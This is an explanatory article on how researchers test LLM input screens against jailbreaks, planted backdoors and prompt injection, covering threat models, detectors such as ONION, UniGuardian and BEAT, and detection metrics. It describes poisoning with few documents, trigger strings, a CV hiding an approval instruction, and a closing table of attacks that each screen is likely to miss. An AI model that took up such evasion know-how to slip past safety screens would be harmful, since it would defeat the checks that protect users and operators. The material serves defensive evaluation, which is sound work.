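# Testing LLM input screens with backdoor attacks and jailbreak prompts: how robustness is measured

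## What is an input screen, and what do backdoors and jailbreaks ask it to catch?

An input screen flags or blocks prompts to a large language model (LLM) that look like attacks. It is often part of the software that companies put around LLMs they offer to the public. Researchers also use the terms "guardrail", "safety filter" and "detector", sometimes with a broader meaning. The model behind the screen is called the target model. Some screens use only the text of the prompt, while others run the prompt through the target model and measure how the model reacts.

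Researchers test screens mainly with two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its safety training tells it to refuse. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model, during training or by editing its weights, that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the prompt. A screen has to detect very different things in the two cases, though both can look much alike from outside because a prompt goes in and a bad answer comes out.

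### Where the screen sits

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as one expression:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

Here P is the prompt. The inner filter either passes P unchanged or replaces it with a block signal or a canned reply. The LLM answers what it receives, and the outer filter passes or replaces that answer in the same way. An attack succeeds only if the inner filter passes the prompt, the outer filter passes the answer, and a judge (often another model) finds that the answer serves the attacker's harmful goal. Xin and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for attacking the LLM alone, which reveals little about how well the same attack would work against a deployed system.

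The input screen is the inner filter. It does not always finish before the model starts, although the notation suggests that it does. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey format in security research), sort guardrails by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing. Some screens read the model's internal state while it processes the prompt, and some query the model several times before they release an answer. They still count as input screens because they classify the prompt. Screening before the model runs avoids spending computation on bad prompts, but a screen that uses the model has more evidence to work with.

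Safety training changes the model's weights so that the model itself refuses harmful requests, whereas a screen leaves the weights alone. The output filter, the outer one in the expression, checks what the model actually wrote, which helps when a prompt's aim is disguised. But Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a separate survey in the same format, that checking the output cannot undo an action the model has already taken through a tool.

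Before training a model, the developer tries to filter out poisoned documents, which an attacker has altered or inserted. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that finding such documents in a large corpus may be very difficult. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A developer could easily miss them, so NIST includes detecting triggers when the model is used among the proposed defences.

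### Jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection

As a harmless example of a jailbreak, suppose a model refuses to explain how to open a certain lock. A user then asks for a short story in which a locksmith teaches an apprentice, and the model includes the instructions in the dialogue. Other jailbreaks encode the request, translate it into a less common language or split it into pieces. In every case, the model must still be able to recover the request from the disguised prompt in order to answer it.

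Souly and colleagues also trained a harmless backdoor into an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. They continued its training on data in which the text switched from English to German after a trigger string. The model then wrote English as usual until the trigger appeared, and continued in German. Strings that resembled the trigger mostly did not cause the switch. So someone experimenting with such a model will probably see nothing odd, even if they come close to the trigger by accident.

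*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) divides a backdoor attack into two stages, injection and activation. An input screen can catch the attack only at activation. The trigger it has to spot may be a meaningless token, such as "cf" in front of a film review, but it can also be an ordinary sentence, a particular sentence structure or a style such as mock-Shakespearean English. The terminology is not fully settled. NIST allows "trojan" as a near-synonym, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes examples placed in the prompt itself as one way a backdoor can enter. That wider definition includes attacks that never alter the model, so it blurs the contrast with jailbreaks that matters most for testing screens.

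Prompt injection is text hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, that redirects the model from the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The attack works because an LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them.

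The software developer Willison (2024) has complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. NIST's terms show how the confusion arises. NIST uses "indirect prompt injection" only for cases like the CV, and "direct prompt injection" for a user trying to override the application designer's instructions, which a jailbreak may also do.

### Why the two main tests differ

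In a jailbreak, the model has not been tampered with and the prompt contains the harmful request, so a screen can help by classifying what the prompt requests. In a backdoor attack, the model itself has been tampered with, and the prompt only has to contain the trigger. Suppose the operator uses the model to sort reviews, and the backdoor makes it label every triggered review as positive. A screen that checks for weapons, violence or hate speech would find none of these in the film review with "cf" in front of it.

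Llama Guard and similar classifiers sort text into a predefined list of harm categories. In *UniGuardian*, Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) object that an attacker may want something these categories don't count as unsafe, such as a flipped classification, a corrupted step of reasoning or a leaked system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

Conversely, a screen can be designed to look for backdoor triggers and ignore jailbreaks. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes instructions for an LLM trigger inspector to search only for candidate triggers and not to evaluate whether the prompt is harmful. A screen built this way should let ordinary jailbreaks through, so it would score very poorly on a jailbreak benchmark even when working as intended.

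Some triggered prompts do look harmful, though. In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) study what they call backdoor unalignment, in which the trigger switches off the model's refusals. The attacker then has to send a harmful request along with the trigger, which gives a harm classifier something to detect.

A catch can mean different things in the two tests. In a pilot measurement, Yi and colleagues compared 100 benign prompts, 100 harmful prompts, and the same harmful prompts with the trigger added. Their screen is meant to flag only the triggered prompts, since the backdoored model already refuses harmful prompts without the trigger. Xin and colleagues pair 417 harmful prompts with 417 benign ones on matching topics and count any flagged harmful prompt as a detection. A classifier that blocked every harmful request would do very well on Xin and colleagues' test, but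 on Yi and colleagues' test it would raise a false alarm on each harmful prompt that lacked the trigger.

Backdoors and jailbreaks can arguably still be treated as one problem. Some jailbreaks use a fixed suffix or template that works across many different requests, and Yi and colleagues regard these as a kind of natural trigger. Lin and colleagues go further and group backdoors, prompt injection and adversarial prompts (prompts perturbed to mislead the model) as "prompt trigger attacks". If all of these attacks measurably shift the model's behaviour, a screen that measures the shift may work without identifying whether the prompt or the weights caused it. This argument applies only to screens that observe how the model reacts, not to those that check only the text.

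### Who attacks, and what each side can see

NIST classifies attackers by what they control: their own queries, outside resources that the model reads, the training data, or the model's weights. The three attacks fit this scheme roughly as follows.

| | Jailbreak | Backdoor | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | The user | A supplier of data or models, who may later act as a user | A third party |
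| What the attacker controls | Queries | Training data or weights, then queries | Documents, web pages or emails |
| Target model | Sound | Tampered with | Sound |
| What reaches the screen | A harmful request, often in disguise | A trigger, with or without a harmful request | An instruction inside material meant as data |

The attackers in the backdoor column differ widely in strength. Souly and colleagues assume someone who can alter a fixed number of training examples, either through the public web or, for the later fine-tuning stage, by infiltrating the contractors who write the data. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes an attacker who prepares and publishes an entire model but can't control what people do with it after downloading it. Yi and colleagues assume an attacker who keeps the weights and offers the model only as an online service.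 This attacker attracts developers with a useful speciality, such as strength in a particular language, then sends triggered queries to the applications they build on the model.

That choice also determines what the defender can see. Yi and colleagues distinguish black-box defences, which get only the model's output text, from grey-box defences, which also get output probabilities, and white-box defences, which can access the model's parameters. Their defender is a customer of the attacker's service, so it gets only text. Lin and colleagues place the screen with the model's provider, who can read the raw scores behind each output token. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) goes further and lets the defender inspect the internal activations, reasonably arguing that defenders usually host the model themselves.

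The threat model in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) does not fit neatly into this scheme. The defender has downloaded the suspect model, and so presumably has its weights on disk, yet the paper assumes no access to them on the grounds that people who download models typically cannot compare them with the originals. That limits what the defender can learn from the weights, but a better-equipped defender in the same position would not have this limitation.

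The same labels also describe attackers, which often causes confusion. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the target model's inputs and outputs. A black-box defence may face a white-box attacker. In Yi and colleagues' scenario, for example, the attacker built the model, while the defender can only send it text.

### Attack settings

A detection score therefore applies to one attack setting, meaning a specific combination of attack type, task, target model, and attacker knowledge and budget. Hong and colleagues formalise a similar idea for jailbreak research. They describe each experiment by its target model, attack, defence, dataset and judge, and write that "changing any element changes the security question." They also include details such as detection thresholds and query budgets in this configuration.

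Their experiments show why the description should include the target model. With no defence in place, the models they ran locally sometimes answered a harmful request in its plain form but failed to give a harmful answer once an attack had rewritten it. This happened for 20.3% of matched prompts, compared with 4.2% for models available only through an online interface. In some cases the local models could not follow the rewritten request. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model that is too weak to understand the attack, and a screen in front of such a model could get credit for safety it did not provide.

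The attacker's knowledge of the screen matters at least as much. A static test uses a fixed set of attack prompts made without reference to the screen. An adaptive attacker knows the screen, or probes it, and changes the attack to get past it. The distinction matters because, as David C warns about blocklists, a filter can block a known phrase, but there are endless ways to rephrase the instruction.

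PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one LLM rewrites a prompt based on another LLM's replies, adapts to the system it queries. If researchers run PAIR against a model with no screen and then replay the finished prompts against a screen, the test of the screen is static, even though the method is adaptive.

Jailbreakers and backdoor attackers also adapt differently. A jailbreaker can try a prompt, see it fail and try another, and so can respond to the defence already in place. A backdoor attacker must choose the trigger before releasing the model. After release, the attacker can still vary the wording around the trigger, but cannot add a new trigger without regaining control of the model's training or weights. *Plato's Form* (2026), which studies how to remove backdoors from submitted models, therefore assumes an attacker who anticipates the defence and designs the backdoor around it.

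A screen's score in one setting can be a very weak predictor of its scores in others. BEAT, a screen built by Yi and colleagues, is an example. It attaches the incoming prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and treats a large change in the model's answers as the sign of a trigger. Yi and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.996. AUROC is the probability that a random attack gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT on other backdoored models and found that it performed at or below chance on four of them. On two base models, which had not been through safety training, the AUROC was 0.042 and 0.099.

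Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the detector picked up a difference between triggered and clean prompts but read it backwards. BEAT relies on a trigger to break down refusals, and these models had no safety training to make them refuse reliably, so clean prompts changed their answers more than triggered ones did. Reversing the rule would have produced a respectable detector for those two models. But a defender who does not know the trigger has no triggered prompts to test with, and so has no obvious way to find out which direction is right.

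## How does an input screen decide that a prompt is suspicious?

Most input screens give a prompt a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The score usually measures a side effect that attacks tend to have, such as odd wording or an unstable answer. BEAT, for example, relies on a change in refusals. An attack that lacks the side effect a screen measures will score like an ordinary prompt.

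Screens also differ in how much access to the model they need. Hong and colleagues sort detection methods by whether they examine the input, the output, or the model's hidden activations or gradients. A screen that examines only the input can run in front of any model, even one the operator rents through an online interface.

### Perplexity and ONION

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (the words or word pieces that a model reads), it is

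PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to token wᵢ after reading the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as for a guess among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

The simplest perplexity filter scores the whole prompt and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Wang and colleagues list two such filters from 2023 and consider them useful only against attacks like GCG, a jailbreak method that uses a model's gradients to search for a string to append to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish, which raises the prompt's perplexity in a way that a jailbreak in fluent prose does not.

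Perplexity can also miss a single trigger word in a long prompt, because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose every token in a ten-token film review has a probability of 1/20, and an attacker inserts "cf", which has a probability of 1/20,000. If the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises from 20 to about 37.5. In a 200-token prompt, the same insertion raises it only to 20.7, which no sensible threshold would catch.

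Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ONION*, proposed searching for the odd word itself. Their method removes one word at a time and recomputes the perplexity. *MSDT* (2022) gives the score for word i as

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ the perplexity without word i. In the ten-token review, removing "cf" brings the perplexity back to 20, so "cf" scores 17.5. Removing an ordinary word leaves fewer normal words to dilute "cf", so the perplexity goes up to about 40 and the word scores roughly −2.4.

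ONION was originally a cleaning method. It deletes the words that score above a threshold and passes the rest to the model. *MSDT* gives a range of −100 to 0 for this threshold, so at most settings ONION also deletes some words whose removal makes the text less predictable. Yi et al. and Lin et al. turn ONION into a screen by using the highest word score as the score of the whole prompt.

ONION needs no access to the target model because it can compute perplexity with a small separate model. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. ONION requires one perplexity calculation for the full text and one more for each word. Removing words does not entirely avoid the dilution problem. In the 200-token prompt, "cf" scores only 0.7, and real prompts contain names, typing errors and bits of code that could easily score higher.

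The method works only if the trigger is an odd word. Lin and colleagues tested the trigger "I watched 3D movies", and deleting a word from that sentence may well make the text less predictable, which lowers the score. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also lists triggers that are a long template, a theme or a cue in another language. Some attackers insert a vector directly into the model's embeddings (its numerical representation of the input), which leaves no word to delete.

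### Changing the prompt and watching the answer

Another approach is to change the prompt slightly and see how the target model reacts. STRIP, as *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes it, makes several copies of the input, perturbs each one differently and measures the entropy of the outputs. For a classifier that gives probability p_c to each label c, the entropy is

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

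Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across the labels. Perturbed copies of a clean review may lose the words that made it positive, so the model's predictions vary. If the copies still contain a trigger, the model keeps producing the attacker's label with high confidence, so the screen treats low entropy as suspicious.

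This makes sense when the attacker wants one fixed label, but much less sense for backdoor unalignment, where the desired output changes with each harmful request, so there is no single output for the copies to share.

*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also looks for unusual stability, but it uses one deliberately chosen perturbation. The defender picks a rare word and trains its embedding until adding the word to clean text clearly lowers the model's probability for its original answer. Adding the word to triggered text has little effect because the trigger still controls the output, so a small drop in probability is suspicious. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* used "cf" as the defender's word, which many attackers also use as a trigger.

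Training that word requires computing gradients through the target model, which takes a lot of compute and memory for an LLM. Lin and colleagues report that RAP ran out of memory on their models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, although their runtime comparison gives times for it at both sizes. Once the word is trained, the check takes little compute because it only compares the model's output with and without the word.

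SmoothLLM was designed for jailbreaks and treats instability under small changes as the warning sign. It randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt (ten by default), lets the target model answer each copy and takes a vote. A string found by an optimiser such as GCG should stop working when a few of its characters change, while an ordinary request should remain understandable. The screen needs only the model's text output, but it has to wait for all ten answers. Because it depends on those answers, Wang and colleagues class it as a post-processing guardrail, though it judges the prompt.

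The vote needs a rule for telling a refusal from a harmful answer, and SmoothLLM uses a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This rule works better for jailbreaks than for backdoors. In Lin and colleagues' backdoor tests, the planted behaviour is a polite apology for being unable to answer. The phrase list would count this apology as a refusal, so the screen would treat a successful attack as safe behaviour.

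Later methods in this family paraphrase or translate the prompt. *JailGuard* has 18 ways of altering text and images, and compares how much the answers to the altered versions differ. Paraphrasing and translation can disrupt attacks that survive a few typing errors, but they take more processing per prompt.

STRIP flags stable outputs and SmoothLLM flags unstable ones, but the same backdoored model can show both signs, depending on whether the change hits the trigger. If the trigger "cf" is one word in a long review, most perturbed copies will keep it and produce the attacker's label, while the model will behave normally on the few copies that lose it. The output then looks very stable on average, but the largest single change, which UniGuardian uses, is big.

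### UniGuardian in detail

UniGuardian, the screen that Lin and colleagues built for what they call prompt trigger attacks, masks a few words at a time and measures how much the target model's predictions shift. It works as follows:

1. The target model answers the prompt as written. This base answer has k tokens.
2. The screen makes n copies of the prompt and replaces m randomly chosen words in each with a mask token.
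3. It feeds each masked copy to the target model together with the base answer, and records the logits at every position of that answer. Logits are the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities.
4. It computes how far the logits for each copy differ from the logits for the original prompt.
5. It standardises these n differences and takes the largest as the suspicion score.

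In step 3, the screen checks how likely the model's original answer still is given each masked copy of the prompt. The model does not write a new answer for each copy. If a trigger caused the original answer, covering the trigger should make that answer much less likely, while covering any other word should have far less effect.

The difference for copy i is

Sᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢⱼ) − σ(L_bⱼ))²

Here Lᵢⱼ is the logit at position j for the masked copy, L_bⱼ is the logit at the same position for the original prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the formula does not specify how to combine them. The score mostly reflects changes in logits near zero. If a logit falls from 2 to 0, its sigmoid falls from 0.88 to 0.50, and the squared difference is about 0.15.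 If it falls from 10 to 8, the sigmoid barely changes, and the squared difference is less than one ten-millionth.

By default, the number of copies, n, is twice the prompt's length in words, L, and the number of words masked in each copy, m, is the larger of 1 and L^0.3. A 100-word prompt therefore gets 200 copies with about four masked words each. Each word has a 4% chance of being masked in any one copy, and the chance that no copy masks it is 0.96²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 3,000. Masking each word exactly once, in its own copy, would guarantee coverage with half as many copies. Lin and colleagues use this simpler scheme in one controlled test, but prefer random groups because they can reveal effects that depend on several words together.

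Their theoretical argument supports this design less than it first seems to. The main proposition is that removing a trigger word raises the model's loss (its prediction error) on the attacker's target output far more than removing other words does. However, the proof assumes a minimum gap between the two effects, and they add that optimising an attack does not by itself produce such a gap. The proof therefore shows only that a large enough difference in sensitivity to the masks leads to a difference in loss. Experiments are needed to show whether real triggers have that sensitivity.

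To illustrate standardising, suppose there are ten masked copies. Nine have a difference of 0.01, and the tenth, whose mask covers the trigger, has a difference of 0.21.

- The mean is (9 × 0.01 + 0.21) / 10 = 0.03.
- The standard deviation is √((9 × 0.02² + 0.18²) / 10) = 0.06.
- The top z-score is (0.21 − 0.03) / 0.06 = 3.

Now suppose the tenth copy had a difference of only 0.02. The mean would be 0.011, the standard deviation 0.003 and the top z-score again 3. A plain z-score measures how much the largest difference stands out from the others in the same prompt, regardless of how large the differences are overall. A clean prompt with one mildly important word could therefore score as high as a prompt with a powerful trigger.

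A z-score among n values cannot exceed √(n − 1), so the highest possible score is 3 with ten copies and about 14 with 200. Yet Lin and colleagues report that triggered prompts in their backdoor tests can score above 4,000. A plain z-score that high would require more than 16 million copies, which at the default setting means a prompt of over eight million words.

The calculation behind those scores must therefore differ from the one described in the paper, which mentions only z-scores. The screen might, for instance, compare the largest difference with the mean and standard deviation of the other copies' differences alone, which can produce a very large score if those differences barely vary. The paper gives no such formula, so anyone rebuilding UniGuardian from the text could end up with a different screen.

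Lin and colleagues got the highest accuracy on jailbreak prompts with thresholds of 4.02 and 4.27 for two target models, which is consistent with a plain z-score. In a 100-word prompt with one trigger word, about 8 of the 200 copies would cover the trigger. If those 8 all shifted equally and the rest did not shift, the highest z-score would be about 4.9. But under plain z-scoring with the default number of copies, a prompt of eight words or fewer could never reach 4.02, however strong its trigger.

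UniGuardian needs logits, so it cannot protect a customer who gets only text. It also requires a lot of computation, because the number of masked copies grows with the length of the prompt. Lin and colleagues reduce the delay by processing the original prompt and its masked copies in parallel. After each step, the screen adds the next token generated from the original prompt to every copy and updates the differences. On a set of prompt injections, this cut the average time for a 32-billion-parameter model from 18.36 to 7.31 seconds per prompt. The extra computation is still needed, and the score is complete only when the model finishes its answer, so an operator who streams the answer word by word may get the verdict too late.

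UniGuardian relies on the attack failing when a few words are removed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that extensively rewriting a prompt weakens the signal, and that UniGuardian cannot handle attacks that restyle the entire prompt. If the trigger is mock-Shakespearean English, for example, masking four words leaves most of the trigger in place.

### BEAT's harmful probe

BEAT checks for a trigger without having to locate it in the prompt. It puts the same harmful request, called the probe, before each incoming prompt. A trigger in the incoming prompt should make the model answer the probe as well. Without a trigger, the model should still refuse the probe, even if the incoming prompt is harmful.

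The probe has to be harmful, because a backdoored model answers a harmless question in much the same way with or without the trigger. Harmful answers can be about anything, but refusals tend to look alike, so a defender who uses refusals doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants.

A defender with access to the model's probabilities could compare its output distributions directly. BEAT has only the model's text, so it estimates the distributions from samples. It collects ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the incoming prompt attached, and keeps the first ten words of each answer. Refusals usually show up in the opening words, and longer samples add noise, such as the different reasons a model gives for refusing.

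A small language model then turns each sample into a vector that represents its meaning. BEAT compares the two sets of vectors with the Earth Mover's Distance, the least total cost of turning one set into the other:

EMD = min over f of Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ · d(Yᵢ, Y′ⱼ)

Here d is the cosine distance between answer Yᵢ from the first set and answer Y′ⱼ from the second, and fᵢⱼ is the share of weight that moves from one to the other. Every answer has a weight of 1/10. Because the weights are equal and the sets are the same size, the calculation amounts to pairing the answers so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible.

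Suppose all refusals have a distance of 0 from each other and 0.8 from any compliant answer. The model refuses the probe alone in all ten trials. With a triggered prompt attached, it complies in seven of ten. The best pairing matches three refusals with refusals and leaves seven mismatched pairs, so the average distance is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If attaching a harmless prompt leads the model to comply once in ten trials, the distance is 0.08, and a threshold between the two values separates the triggered prompt from the harmless one.

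BEAT can store the answers to the bare probe and reuse them, so each new prompt requires ten short samples. Yi and colleagues describe this as a single forward pass, which seems to understate the computation, although a server can generate the ten samples in parallel. In their scenario, the attacker hosts the model and would see the same harmful request in front of every customer prompt.

They choose the probe from ten candidates by generating several answers to each and picking the candidate with the most consistent answers. They reason that a safety-trained model refuses such a probe nearly every time, which leaves the most room for a trigger to change the result. But a probe that the model complies with every time could also score highly, and the selection rule would not distinguish it from one the model refuses.

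The screen can catch a trigger only if the trigger also switches off refusals for a request the attacker did not write, and still works when attached to that request. Yi and colleagues treat sentence-structure triggers as a hard case because joining two texts can alter the structure. A backdoor that only flips the labels of film reviews would not affect refusals, so BEAT would have no change to measure. False alarms are also possible. A harmless prompt that asks the model to reply in French might change the opening words of a refusal enough to increase the distance.

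### Trained classifiers

Prompt Guard and Llama Guard classify text without testing how the target model reacts to it. Both are trained on labelled examples, and they differ mainly in what the labels describe.

Meta built Prompt Guard, a classifier with 86 million parameters, by fine-tuning the multilingual text model mDeBERTa on a varied collection of attacks. It reads the prompt and outputs a probability for each of its labels. Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a fine-tuned Llama language model, and its third generation includes versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard generates text stating whether the content is unsafe and, if so, which harm category it belongs to.

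Prompt Guard mainly detects attack style, while Llama Guard detects harmful content. A style detector may miss a direct request for instructions to build a weapon, because the request contains no role play, strange suffix or attempt to override earlier instructions. A harm classifier should flag it. In contrast, a prompt that tells the model to forget all previous instructions and write a limerick about cheese is worded like a typical attack but asks for something harmless.

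Neither approach is obviously better. A style detector can leave direct harmful requests to the target model, which should refuse them without help. A harm classifier doesn't need to recognise the disguise if it can still recognise the request underneath. Surveys and benchmarks can easily blur this distinction. Wang and colleagues, for example, group Prompt Guard, a style detector, with methods that judge how harmful an input is.

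Once trained, classifiers usually need less computation than other screens, because they read the prompt once and don't need the target model. Training them takes substantial data and computation, as Wang and colleagues note. The computation and delay involved in screening also depend on how a researcher uses the classifier. Lin and colleagues gave Prompt Guard only the prompt, but gave Llama Guard both the prompt and the target model's answer. Llama Guard's classification was therefore based on more information, but had to wait until the model had finished. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers belong to the same broad family and follow written rules about what to allow.

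A classifier is limited by its training data, so Prompt Guard may miss a disguise unlike any attack it was trained on. Wang and colleagues cite DrAttack, a jailbreak method that splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, as a way past screens that examine the prompt before the model runs. Classifiers may also miss backdoor triggers, because no general training set can include every string an attacker might choose.

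### Gradients and LLM judges

GradSafe uses the target model's own safety training to judge the prompt. It pairs the prompt with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss on that opening. The gradient shows how each parameter would have to change to make the opening more likely. GradSafe does not make the change. It only compares the gradient with reference gradients from known harmful prompts, using the parameters that respond most consistently to such prompts. In outline, the score is

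score = average of cos(g(prompt), g(unsafe reference))

where g is the gradient for one group of these safety-critical parameters, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. The intuition is that making a safety-trained model say "Sure" to a harmful request would mean undoing some of its safety training. That should affect similar parameters for many different requests. For harmless requests there is no refusal to undo, so the gradients have less in common with the reference.

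Wang and colleagues describe two related methods. Gradient Cuff compares the size of a gradient linked to refusal with a threshold, and Token Highlighter uses gradients to find which words in a prompt push the model towards agreeing. All these methods need access to the model's weights. GradSafe works without generating an answer, but a backward pass through a large model takes a lot of memory.

Backdoor attacks could be hard for GradSafe to detect. Once a trigger has switched off the model's refusals, the model may already be likely to respond "Sure", so the gradient might look more like that of a harmless request. Like BEAT, GradSafe also needs a safety-trained model.

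Finally, an operator can ask an LLM whether a prompt looks like an attack. Lin and colleagues give an LLM judge the prompt and the target model's answer, and ask whether it would allow the prompt to reach a chatbot. The judge must answer yes or no before explaining its answer, and the screen treats anything other than "yes" as a sign of an attack. Wang and colleagues describe more elaborate versions. SelfDefend first has an LLM summarise what the user wants and then judges that intention, while GuardReasoner has the model reason through the possible harms before giving a verdict.

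An LLM judge needs no access to the target model's internals and can provide a readable explanation of its decision. It is slower than a small classifier, especially if it reasons at length. Because the judge reads the prompt, an attacker can include instructions aimed at it. A meaningless trigger such as "cf" is also hard to catch, because it reveals no intent to a judge that sees only the prompt.

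The choice of judge can distort a backdoor test. If the backdoored target model is also the judge, the judge's question contains the trigger. A backdoor that makes the model apologise could then produce an apology instead of "yes", and the screen would flag the prompt. The flag would be correct, but it would result from the trigger activating the backdoor in the judge rather than from the judge detecting the attack.

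### The attack each screen is likely to miss

The table pairs each mechanism with an attack that lacks the side effect the mechanism depends on. Such an attack may still fail, because the target model may refuse or another safeguard may catch it.

| Mechanism | Assumption | Attack that would violate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-prompt perplexity | Attack text is much less predictable than ordinary text | A jailbreak in fluent prose |
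| ONION | The trigger is an odd word, and removing it makes the text more predictable | A natural sentence used as a trigger |
| STRIP, RAP | The trigger keeps the output stable while other parts of the input change | A backdoor whose output depends on the user's request |
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters break the attack, and refusals are easy to recognise | A role-play jailbreak in plain language |
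| UniGuardian | Masking a few words disables the attack | A style or theme that runs through the whole prompt |
| BEAT | The model reliably refuses the probe, and the trigger switches that refusal off | A backdoor that flips review labels |
| Prompt Guard | The attack resembles the training examples | A new kind of disguise |
| Llama Guard | The harm is visible and fits a listed category | A harmless-looking review with a trigger |
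| GradSafe | Harmful prompts produce similar gradients in a safety-trained model | A trigger that makes the model willing to comply |
| LLM judge | The text reveals the attacker's intention, and the judge ignores instructions inside it | A meaningless trigger, or instructions aimed at the judge |

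## How is detection turned into a number that can be compared?

Every test of an input screen starts with four counts: attacks flagged, attacks missed, harmless prompts flagged and harmless prompts passed. The common metrics combine these counts differently, so the same screen can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

### Detection rate, false positives and precision

The detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of attacks that the screen flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Unlike the other two measures, precision depends heavily on how common attacks are.

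Suppose a service receives a million prompts, and 100 of them are attacks. A screen with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 attacks. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so under 1% of the flagged prompts are attacks. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the screen would flag about 500 harmless prompts, and about 16% of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

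F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

It is low if either of the two is low, and because it includes precision, it also changes with the share of attacks.

| | 1,000 attacks, 1,000 harmless prompts | 100 attacks in a million prompts | The same million, fewer false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
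| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Precision | 99% | 0.9% | 16% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

F1 drops from 0.97 to 0.02 only because attacks are rarer. Accuracy is even less informative here, since a screen that flagged nothing would classify 99.99% of the million prompts correctly.

Published test sets look much more like the balanced one. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. Where a test set mixed both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of it, and no evaluation varied that share. These detectors work on finished sessions rather than incoming prompts, but the arithmetic is the same:

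precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Precision is πD / (πD + (1 − π)F), where π is the share of sessions that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, a detection rate of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every attack detected.

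The false positive rate also depends on the choice of harmless examples. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% when the rest were ordinary sessions and 3.9% when the rest were hard negatives. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it.

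### AUROC and detection at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. Half the width of the plot covers false positive rates above 50%, which hardly any operator would accept. The range from 0% to 1% can add at most 0.01 to the area, so a screen could detect no attacks at a 1% false positive rate and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

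Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a real case almost as extreme. They tested MTK, a screen that compares a prompt's hidden states in the target model with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. One of their twelve jailbreak families was SAA, which adds an adversarial suffix to a request. With Llama 3 as the target model, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on SAA, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, it caught 0.2% of the attacks.

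A screen can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate if the attacks all get similar scores. If every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that lets through 95% of harmless prompts, for a false positive rate of 5%, lies above all the attacks, so the screen misses every one. Raising the allowed false positive rate just past 8% would catch them all. MTK behaved much like this on Llama 2, where its detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

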